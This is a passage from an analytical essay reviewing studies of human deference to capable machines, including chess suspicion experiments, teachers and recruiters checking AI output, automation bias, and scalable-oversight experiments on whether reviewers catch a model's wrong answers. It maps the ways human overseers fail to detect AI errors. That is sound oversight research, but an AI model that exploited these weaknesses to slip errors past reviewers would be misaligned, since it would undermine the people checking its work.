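The first term is her average winnings, the second the pleasure of winning when she might have lost, and the third the pain of losing when she might have won. Differentiating with respect to p shows how much a slightly better chance is worth to her, per unit of probability:

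v[1 − (λ − 1)(1 − 2p)]

Someone who scores 20 has a 65 percent chance of beating the slowest robot and a 25 percent chance of beating the fastest. If λ is 2 and the prize is $2, each extra percentage point feels worth 2.6 cents to her against the slowest robot and 1 cent against the fastest, though it adds 2 cents to her average winnings in both cases. She tries less hard against the fastest robot because she already expects to lose and has less disappointment to avoid.

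Dreyfuss and colleagues then changed one rule and tested 60 new people. The robot's points now helped the person, whose chance of winning became (h + r) / 100. Someone who scores 20 then has a 65 percent chance with the fastest robot and a 25 percent chance with the slowest, so the theory predicts that a faster robot should encourage her. The person's score rose by 0.023 points for each extra robot point, an increase that could be due to chance. But the difference between the two experiments, 0.066 points with a standard error of 0.023, is too large to dismiss as chance. The link between the robot's score and lower self-rated competence was also much weaker, at 0.08 standard deviations compared with 0.27 in the original contest.

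A more capable machine therefore discouraged people only when its success reduced their chance of being paid. A hospital that ranks its reviewers against the AI system puts them in a position like the first group's, while one that rewards them for their joint results with the system puts them in a position more like the second group's. The effect on effort was small, but so was the effect of prize money, since an extra dollar in the original contest raised a person's score by only about 0.3 points.

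Neither experiment included a human competitor, so we can't tell from the results whether a robot discourages people more than an equally fast person would. Kshirsagar and colleagues report that in a similar contest between two people, run earlier by the economists Gill and Prowse, a high score by the first player discouraged the second, especially when the prize was large. Poor odds of winning therefore seem to be enough to discourage people. Counting letters also takes little judgment, and a reviewer who tries 8 percent less hard could become much more or much less than 8 percent worse at catching errors.

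### A chess tournament with secret engine help

The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon organised a tournament in which some players secretly received moves from the engine Stockfish. His student Jordan von Hippel describes it in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*. Eight players met each other twice, for a total of 56 games, without knowing whom they were playing. Before a game, the researchers told some players that they were the "cheater" for that round. At moments the researchers considered critical, they sent these players Stockfish's preferred moves. A player could ignore the suggestions to avoid looking suspicious.

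After each game, players estimated the probability that their opponent had cheated, and at the end of the tournament they could lodge complaints. They gained a point for each correct complaint and lost a point for each false one. A cheater lost 1.5 points if their opponent complained. Because the prize money depended on these points, players had a reason to complain only when they believed their opponent had cheated.

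Pedro Pinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* summarises a podcast in which Smerdon described the results. Players who thought they had faced a cheater played worse in that game and in the rest of the tournament. Most of them reported a feeling of inevitability and powerlessness that carried over into later games. The accusations were correct 69 percent of the time.

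This sounds like Kasparov's account of game 2, and of all these studies it comes closest to showing that believing the opponent is a machine harms play. Chessable, a chess-course company that supported the research, confirms that the researchers assigned the cheating at random, but they did not assign the suspicion. Smerdon found that the best predictor of an accusation was the player's own blunders, whether or not the opponent had cheated. He suspects that players were partly shifting the blame for their own bad play.

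Playing badly could make players suspicious, and that alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose players are in poor form in 50 of 100 games, and suspicion has no effect on their moves. If they suspect their opponent in 40 percent of the games they play in poor form and in 10 percent of the others, they will be suspicious in 25 games, and in poor form in 20 of those (80 percent). They will be in poor form in only 30 of the 75 games without suspicion (40 percent). Suspicion will therefore seem to have made them play much worse.

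Poor form can also carry over from one game to the next, which would explain the weaker play in later games. Suppose someone in poor form today has a 60 percent chance of being in poor form in the next game, compared with 40 percent for everyone else. The suspicious players will then be in poor form in 56 percent of their next games and the others in 48 percent, even though suspicion has no effect on their play.

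Opponents were no more suspicious of cheaters who played many engine moves than of those who played few. This makes it less likely that suspicious players did badly only because they had faced more engine moves. It also strengthens the reverse explanation, that playing badly made them suspicious, because their own blunders are then the most likely source of the suspicion. With only eight players, one or two who were both distrustful and out of form could have produced much of the result. Pinhata does not report how much worse the suspicious players did.

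The tournament provides better evidence about the players who received help, since the researchers chose them at random. These players did better overall when they cheated, but only because of the engine's moves. On the moves they had to find themselves, they played below their usual strength. Smerdon said they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. An overseer has nothing to feel guilty about, but distraction might affect her in the same way if she has to think for herself right after reading the work of a much stronger system. Alternatively, the engine's moves may have led to positions the players didn't understand, which would have made their next moves harder.

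### Suspicion without a measure of play

For *La percepción de ajedrecistas expertos sobre las trampas en ajedrez online*, Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez (2025) interviewed 24 expert players after online games against anonymous opponents. In each of the 12 pairs, one player had no help, while the other could consult an engine either freely or up to three times per game. The researchers did not tell any of the players that there were different conditions.

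In an earlier blog post about the study, *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, the two researchers wrote that merely suspecting an opponent of using an engine harmed a player's performance. The 2025 article does not repeat this claim, and the study cannot support it. The researchers did not measure the quality of players' moves, and only one of the 12 players without help reported any suspicion. Suspicion was more common among players who were using an engine themselves, but the quality of their moves would have depended partly on the engine.

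The interviews are more useful for understanding what makes people suspicious, and here they contradict Smerdon's findings. Players who felt they were playing badly tended not to suspect their opponents. One man thought he had played terribly and decided that his opponent had found the good moves by luck. A likely reason is that Smerdon's players knew that cheating was part of the tournament, whereas the Spanish players assumed that a university experiment would treat everyone alike. People may blame a machine for their own mistakes only if they already have reason to think one is involved.

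One player suggested playing fast against an opponent who might be using an engine, because consulting an engine takes time and the opponent might run out. A player who did this would make more errors even without panicking. Hurrying can be sensible when both sides have a clock, but it would make no sense for an overseer, who gains nothing by finishing before the system.

The evidence on Hans Niemann has the opposite gap, because it includes a measure of how well his opponents played but not of whether they suspected him. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen lost to Niemann and withdrew from their tournament, which many people took as an accusation of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in online games but denied ever cheating at the board. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* (2022) reports that Kenneth Regan, an expert on detecting cheating in chess, examined two years of Niemann's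 games and found no reason to suspect him. At the Capablanca Memorial, which Niemann won, he played about as accurately as Regan's model predicted, but his opponents played worse than it predicted.

The dates make it unlikely that they played badly because they thought they were facing an engine. A data file linked from Regan's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022) places the tournament in April 2022, about five months before Carlsen's withdrawal. Some opponents may have heard rumours by then, but the figures don't show what they believed.

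This event also poses a selection problem, because amateur investigators had singled it out as proof of Niemann's guilt, and a player who wins a tournament with his normal level of play has probably benefited from other people's mistakes. Some players are also unusually good at provoking errors. Regan's system identifies Mikhail Tal and Alexei Shirov as notable examples, and they did so without any rumour about engines. A note on Regan's data page at the University at Buffalo (2022) explains that all the Niemann data posted there come from the system's screening stage, which Regan describes as a simple score of how closely a player's moves match an engine's, without formal statistical judgments.

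### Players who thought longer against the strongest engine

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) found that players' performance did not collapse against a superhuman opponent. Each of the 24 players, mostly amateurs of moderate strength, played two five-minute games against each of four opponents. The opponents were a human weaker than most of the players; Maia, an engine trained on human games to copy human moves; a weakened version of Stockfish; and Stockfish at full strength, which is far better than any human. The games began from roughly level positions, and the opponent always took about ten seconds per move so that its speed would not reveal whether it was human.

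Eisma and colleagues asked players to think aloud and told them that their task was to work out whether the opponent was a human or an engine, not to win. Players took longer over their moves against full-strength Stockfish than against the other opponents and made slightly better ones, though they nearly always lost. They recognised it as an engine in 36 of 48 games.

The better moves may come partly from the method of scoring. The researchers converted Stockfish's evaluation of each position into an estimated winning percentage and measured how much of that percentage each move gave away. With the evaluation E in hundredths of a pawn, the conversion simplifies to

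100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368E))

A mistake worth one pawn loses a player 9 percentage points in a level position, about 4 if she is already five pawns behind, and less than 1 if she is ten behind. Players often reached lost positions against full-strength Stockfish, so their later mistakes lost them few points. Analyzing only the positions that were still level would show more clearly whether they really played better.

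The longer thinking times have a similar problem, because games against full-strength Stockfish ended in fewer moves, and a player with five minutes for the whole game can spend more time on each move if she makes fewer. Still, these averages give no sign that players rushed or stopped trying, which one would expect if a superior opponent usually caused panic or effort withdrawal.

The instructions may have helped. Players who don't have to win have less reason to worry about the result, and looking for signs of a machine gives them a reason to keep studying the opponent's moves even in a hopeless position. An overseer doesn't have to win either, but she often has much more at stake than these players did. The experiment had no group told to win, so it cannot show how much the instructions mattered.

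The players' guesses would allow a better comparison. In 14 of the 48 games against the human, players thought he was an engine, and in the other 34 they correctly took him for a human. Comparing move quality between these two sets of games would hold the opponent constant while the players' beliefs differed. Eisma and colleagues instead compared the four opponents with one another. Comparing games by the players' guesses would still leave the reverse explanation open, because players guessed after the game and might have based their guess on how badly it had gone.

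### Keeping the moves and changing the label

None of these experiments assigned beliefs at random while keeping the opponent's moves identical, so they don't show whether belief alone makes chess players worse. A researcher could test this by describing the same opponent differently to different players. Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez planned something similar, varying the rating shown beside an opponent's name to see how it affected suspicion, but the online platform did not allow it.

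Players would probably believe the descriptions. In the Delft experiment, players took Maia for a human in 33 of 48 games, almost as often as they took the real human for one, so a researcher could plausibly present Maia as either a human or a machine. Smerdon ran an online test in which more than 4,000 players with verified ratings each judged whether there was cheating in seven games from his tournament. Although they could see an engine's evaluation after every move, they were right only about 54 percent of the time, and those with more than ten years of experience were right only 58 percent of the time.

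In whole games, the opponent's moves would not stay identical for long, because different replies from the players lead to different positions. A better test would give every player the same positions, show the opponent's last move in each, and ask for a reply. Some of those last moves should be mistakes, to test whether players still look for errors by an opponent they believe to be superhuman. Other positions should look lost but still be drawable, like the one in which Kasparov resigned, and players should be free to resign.

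The experiment would need four descriptions of the opponent, assigned at random: a human of the player's own strength, a much stronger human, an engine of the player's own strength, and a much stronger engine. Suppose players lose an average of 30 centipawns per move against both equal opponents and 33 against both stronger ones. Perceived strength would then harm their play, whether or not they thought the opponent was a machine. If they lost 33 against both engines and 30 against both humans, the harm would come from believing that the opponent was a machine. If they lost 33 against only the stronger engine and 30 against the other three, the harm would come from the combination of the two beliefs, which is what people usually fear about superhuman AI.

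The researcher might not have to deceive anyone. In many positions, players and engines of very different strengths have all chosen the same move, so each description could be true. She would also have to offer a meaningful reward for good replies, because people who don't care about the result are unlikely to choke.

The same design suits reviewing even better than it suits chess, because an AI system can finish its output before anyone sees it. Researchers have already tried this kind of relabelling with teachers.

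## Do reviewers let more errors pass when they think the system is better than they are?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a mark that someone else had supposedly given. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five parts were correct. The recommended mark was always 5 out of 10. This was too low in the harsh version, where four parts were correct and the work deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one part was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. They randomly assigned the version and the label each teacher saw.

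Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair mark. A teacher who fully corrected the error scored 0, and one who left the 5 unchanged scored 3.

| Recommended mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
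| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. The paper describes the gap between their final marks and the fair mark as 22 percent larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the average gap for a colleague's mark. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. Both differences are small compared with the errors teachers made under either label. When the harsh mark was labeled as a colleague's and the checklist was on the screen, they still ended up almost 1.4 points from the fair mark, so they corrected only about half of a three-point error.

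The label made no clear difference for lenient marks. Teachers may still have treated the two sources differently, because the range in the table includes effects in either direction as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed reliably between the harsh and lenient versions.

None of the teachers saw a correct mark, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label made them worse at telling right marks from wrong ones or just more reluctant to raise any mark. More reluctant teachers would also leave more of an AI's correct marks alone, which would be an improvement. Each teacher judged only one exercise, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, so the result is weak evidence about someone marking forty scripts in an evening.

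### Did the teachers think the AI was more able?

Goulas and colleagues varied the label naming the supposed grader, but they only measured how able that grader seemed. After entering their own mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and comprehension from −5 to +5. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Here the label might change the ability rating, which might in turn go with a larger error. By this method, perceived ability accounted for about 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility accounted for about 47 percent. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 percent.

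In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou gives the researchers' explanation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

If teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more able, they should have rated it above the human grader. Yet the paper reports that they rated the human grader as more able in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. The calculation could still give a positive result despite the AI's lower rating if teachers corrected a grader less when they thought less of it, but that would contradict the explanation. The statistical adjustments might have reversed the comparison, though the paper doesn't say that they did. Teachers also rated the grader after deciding whether to change the mark, so, as Silicon Canals points out, those who left it unchanged might have rated the grader highly to justify their decision.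 The 73 percent is therefore weak evidence that the teachers deferred because they believed the AI was better.

The experiment gives firmer evidence that a generally sceptical group of reviewers can still defer. On the same scale from −5 to +5, the teachers averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for whether this would be ethical. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports Megalokonomou's conclusion that distrust did not make them more vigilant. These averages don't show whether the most distrustful teachers deferred as much as the rest.

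The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities, or felt confident with technology, with adjusted differences between 0.44 and 0.53. It was small and uncertain among the others. The ranges for some of these groups overlap, so a school shouldn't conclude that its older teachers are safe reviewers. It also shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be the best at catching errors.

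### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

The teachers had the wrong mark in front of them, but an overseer can also miss an error because nothing draws her attention to it. Researchers who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s distinguished these failures as two forms of automation bias. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, even when other information contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

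The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better. The experiment compared having an aid with having none, so it doesn't show whether a more impressive aid would have done more harm.

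Trained pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots of computerised aircraft flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. When they later described their decisions, some "remembered" signals they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot with such a memory doesn't know that she failed to check. If a hospital asked its reviewers to list what they had examined, they could honestly include things they had not.

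The two kinds of error seem to have partly different causes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Learning to question advice doesn't teach a person where to look when there is none.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought this research together in an account based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once, and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who expects the machine to do its part looks at it less and spends the time on her manual tasks. She can then follow a wrong recommendation or miss a silent failure because she never took in the information that would have exposed it. This can happen even if she isn't in awe of the machine,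 since a modest device that seldom fails is enough.

The cockpit evidence is dated in one respect, because those aids did a narrow job and offered no arguments, whereas a current AI system can argue that a contradictory test result doesn't matter. The explanation based on attention still applies to a physician who reviews the system's diagnoses between her own patients.

A high opinion of a system should make omission errors more likely, because reviewers will take the absence of a flag as stronger evidence that a report is sound. Suppose 5 in 100 reports contain a serious error, and the system flags 80 percent of these and never flags a sound report. About 1 in 100 of the unflagged reports then contains an error. A reviewer who believes the system flags 99 percent of errors will expect an error in only about 1 in 1,900. She will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20, and given her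 belief, she could reasonably stop reading the unflagged reports. These numbers are invented, and the experiments above did not vary what people believed about the aid.

### How a machine's opinion changes people's confidence

People can abandon a correct answer even after looking carefully. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, said which symbol it had, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot partner agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

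In the first experiment, 72.1 percent of the 135 students' initial answers were correct. When the robot disagreed, the students switched 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. In the second experiment, 423 online participants switched in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

Their confidence also followed the robot's opinion. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer became 16 points more confident on average when the robot had agreed with them, and 9.5 points less confident when it had disagreed. The figures were almost the same in the second experiment. These averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much confidence people lost when they were right. But the robot's opinions were random, so they gave people no good reason to become more or less confident.

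Switching made sense given what the participants believed. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and someone who thinks her partner is more accurate should usually take its side. They also switched more often when they were unsure and when they had been wrong. Their mistake was to think the robot was more able than they were. It had told them that it could process such images but might make errors, and they had no record of its performance. A reviewer who judges a system's ability by a product announcement is in much the same position.

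People who rated the robot as more intelligent switched to its answer more often. Holbrook and colleagues collected these ratings after the task and did not try to vary them, so people may have called the robot intelligent because they had followed it. The first experiment tested this by accident, because some students met a life-size physical robot and others saw it projected on a screen. Students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 compared with 3.86 out of 5) but were no more likely to follow it. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect their decisions.

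PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment that varied whether people thought their partner was a machine or a human. With the supposed machine, they felt less confident and switched answers more often, although they performed no worse. Their confidence predicted switching almost three times as strongly as whether their first answer was wrong did. Lowering a reviewer's confidence could therefore make her give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Like the label in the teacher experiment, this experiment varied what people thought their partner was rather than how capable it seemed.

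A system's agreement with a reviewer may be more dangerous than its disagreement. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, found that an assistant's agreement raised people's confidence by 0.96 points on the study's scale, while its disagreement lowered their confidence by only 0.09. The experiment compared a humanlike voice with a machine-like one and did not vary how capable the assistant seemed. When a reviewer and a system make the same mistake, as they often do, the system's agreement will make her more certain that her wrong answer is right.

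Several systems that agree can have a similar effect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that advice from unanimous AI panels raised people's confidence in their judgments about income from 3.90 to 4.41, while advice from divided panels lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26. The experiment varied the number of AIs and whether they agreed, not how able each one seemed. The panel of simulated doctors in Microsoft's diagnostic system could give a physician the same false reassurance.

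### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

A reviewer may also let errors pass because she has calmly decided that checking isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a mathematical model of this. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and she can pay an effort cost C to find the right answer for certain. Let P be the chance that the candidate is good, given what the AI has told her. She checks only if

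C < P < 1 − C

Outside this range, the chance that the AI has misled her is smaller than the cost of checking.

A more accurate AI moves P closer to 0 or 1, so she checks fewer candidates. Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. Dell'Acqua's formulas imply that if the AI alone is right 75 percent of the time, she checks 80 percent of candidates and makes the wrong decision on 1.0 percent. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, she checks only 49 percent and makes the wrong decision on 1.6 percent. With a perfect AI, she makes no wrong decisions. The model therefore predicts that joint accuracy is lowest with an AI that is good but not perfect.

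This assumes that effort always reveals the truth. If a recruiter often gets the answer wrong even when she tries, skipping the check does less damage.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each had a known right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and they read in the instructions which one they had. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. The first 12 applications were practice, and the analysis excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

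The table's figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for recruiters without it plus the paper's adjusted differences. The score depends on whether a decision was right and how confident the recruiter was in it. A confident right decision scores 10, and a confident wrong one scores 1.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' right decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
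| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, but about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI apparently made people work harder, while the better one had little effect on how hard they worked. The groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to reveal information.

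The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The share of right decisions was almost the same with either AI, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker AI did better on the score that includes confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with no AI, by a margin that could be chance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book that wrongly says they did worse.

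Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85 percent accurate AI would have matched its accuracy if they had just copied it. Overruling it lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong were right only 85 percent of the time. This nearly perfect AI improved the accuracy of experienced recruiters by 11 percentage points and that of inexperienced ones by 17. Dell'Acqua attributes the difference to the experienced recruiters' habit of thinking for themselves.

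This is one of the few experiments that varied how capable the AI seemed, but the AI's real quality changed with its description, so the groups saw different recommendations. The descriptions also differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had been performing "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, though he is more hopeful about the difference in time. To isolate the effect of belief, a researcher would have to give both groups the same recommendations.

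The behaviour Dell'Acqua describes is also different from awe. The recruiter in his model knows exactly how accurate the AI is and feels no pressure. She misses an error because she has decided not to look. An awed reviewer might look hard, find the error and then withdraw her objection because she can't believe that such a system would be wrong. A larger reward for each error caught should make the recruiter look more carefully, but it may have little effect on the awed reviewer, who has already found the error.

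### When people follow and when they resist

Several recent studies link belief in an AI's ability with reliance on it. In the simulations reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to hand a task to the AI if they had previously rated it as accurate, and less likely if they had felt confident in their own judgment. Each factor predicted the choice even after the researchers controlled for the other. They measured belief before the decision, which makes this better evidence than ratings given afterwards. Still, something else could have influenced both the belief and the decision, such as how hard the person found the task.

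Experiments on biased AI advice support the same conclusion. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who more readily accepted wrong suggestions from a biased AI also expressed more trust in AI for health (r = 0.35) and found its suggestions more helpful (r = 0.43). Here too, the researchers measured trust but didn't manipulate it. More than 80 percent of participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, so knowing that a system makes mistakes doesn't guarantee that people will reject its next wrong suggestion.

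Users' confidence can also move closer to an AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their first answers differed from the AI's stated confidence by an average of 7.9 points. After they saw its advice and answered again, the gap was 3.0 points. An AI that states high confidence in a wrong answer may therefore make its user more confident too.

That isn't always harmful. In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, users got more questions right when researchers made an AI exaggerate its confidence. People often give good advice too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists, and an overconfident adviser may correct for this. But the gain is in average accuracy, and exaggerated confidence could still make the AI's wrong answers harder to reject.

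People sometimes resist confident advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful after seeing an AI's verdict. The more confidently the AI called a statement deceptive, the further they moved from its verdict. The researchers also varied the AI's overall accuracy. Participants stayed closer to the more accurate AI but still resisted its accusations. When the AI was most confident, their ratings differed from its own by an average of 26.4 points if its accuracy was high and 39.5 points if it was low.

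This doesn't fit well with the idea that a severe machine looks competent. People may have accepted harshness in one experiment and rejected it in the other because a teacher who leaves a 5 in place does nothing new to the student, while a participant who accepts the AI's verdict calls someone a liar. No study has compared the two tasks directly.

People also resist AI advice on moral decisions. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, military participants received ethical advice from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot questioned whether it understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following its advice blindly. But these are the reasons people gave for their decisions, and the Greek teachers show that people can say they distrust AI and still leave its mistakes in place.

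The comparisons of more and less accurate systems suggest that people follow a system more closely when it is better. If they accept its right and wrong answers equally readily, they will also let a larger share of its errors pass. But neither the recruiter experiment nor the one on deception isolates the effect of believing that the system is better. The reviewers in these studies also had a fair chance of reaching the right answer themselves. The teachers only had to count ticks, and the recruiters were right nearly three times in four without help. A reviewer who could not have produced the system's answer has less basis for challenging it.

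## Can people check answers that they could not have produced?

Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished one in a couple of minutes. Scalable oversight aims to give reviewers of AI systems a similar advantage. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early, encouraging result. The experiment is now dated because current models are far stronger than the one it used, but researchers still argue about what it showed.

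Its design, known as sandwiching, uses tasks on which a model beats ordinary people but not experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model, and researchers check their answers against correct ones, which experts can supply. One task consisted of four-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. In another, people had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Participants could question the model in any way they liked.

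| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model beat both the model alone and people without it. But the human figures average only four participants per task, who answered 100 questions under each condition. The researchers left out the best of the five people they had hired for each task. These top performers scored 84 percent on the exams and 89 percent on the stories without help, so they hardly needed the model. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a real overseer does not. Bowman and colleagues did not think their method would be good enough for more capable systems, partly because participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

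### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants said that they cross-examined the model, for example by asking about each possible answer in a fresh conversation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

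The transcripts alone are weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. But some rough arithmetic shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole result. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. To score 57 percent unaided, she must know about 43 percent of the answers. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right with probability m, she will score

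k + (1 − k)m

The model was right 57 percent of the time when the researchers simply asked it each question. With k at 0.43 and m at 0.57, the formula gives about 75 percent, which is what participants scored. Someone using this strategy would reach that score without catching any of the model's errors on subjects she didn't know. Real people have partial knowledge of many subjects, and the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard, so the calculation shows only that the strategy could be enough to produce the participants' score.

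The strategy stops working as models improve. Her lead over the model is k(1 − m), where k is the share of questions she can answer herself and m is the model's accuracy. That lead is 18 percentage points here, but it would be only 2 if the model were right 95 percent of the time. Once the model correctly answers every question she can, her lead disappears, because the model's only errors are on questions where she defers to it.

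The results on the story questions are more hopeful. Conversation length made no difference there, and participants couldn't have known the answers in advance. Many asked the model for a quotation and then searched for it in the text. This check worked because they had the text and the model could not change it.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had answered all 48 questions and got 36 (75 percent) right.

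Participants rated the probability of each answer three times: before they saw the model's answer, after they read it and the model's reasoning, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. The researchers told them the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received a list of research questions the model had written to help them check its answer.

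Participants with the list were right on 73 percent of the questions and those without it on 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have scored 75 percent by copying the model's answers. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. For the 12 questions that the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer. Offering the last 39 participants $15 for each right answer didn't help much either, as they scored 74 or 75 percent.

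A score just under 75 percent means that the average participant rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones. For example, a participant who caught 3 of the 12 errors and rejected 4 of the 36 right answers would score 35 out of 48. In this hypothetical case, she would have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since she rejected 25 percent of the wrong answers and 11 percent of the right ones, but her review would not have improved the final answers.

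The probability ratings show a similar pattern. Between the first rating and the last, the odds that participants gave to the model's answer rose by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong, so they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But the research was meant to expose wrong answers, and on average it left participants more confident in those too. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

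Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The increase in confidence could also be reasonable, because searching for errors and finding none is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong and 20 minutes of research would expose 40 percent of the wrong ones. If a reviewer finds no error in that time, the chance that the answer is right rises from 75 to 83 percent, so she should become more confident even if the answer happens to be wrong.

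But that can't explain why average confidence in the wrong answers rose in the experiment. She should find the error in 4 out of every 10 wrong answers and lose all confidence in those, so her average confidence across all the wrong answers should drop from 75 to 50 percent. Participants therefore seem to have overestimated their chance of finding an error if there was one, unless they had trusted the model too little before they began their research.

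The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73 percent, and two of them, with 90 and 88 percent, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. If their mistakes were independent of the model's, they would have disagreed with it on about 9 of its 12 errors and about 10 of its right answers. A non-expert with a search engine could thus find such errors, and seeing the model's answer may have made people less likely to do so. However, ten people are very few, two of them did little better than chance, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

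The experiment doesn't show that awe of the model caused any of this, because Recchia and colleagues gave everyone the same description of it, so perceived capability did not vary. That description, "correct most of the time", is modest compared with "superhuman". They expect inappropriate deference to become more likely when reviewers believe that a system knows more than they do, but they did not test this. They limit their conclusions to simple procedures like the ones they tried, and say the bias may be weaker with expert reviewers or better procedures.

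### Debate between AI systems

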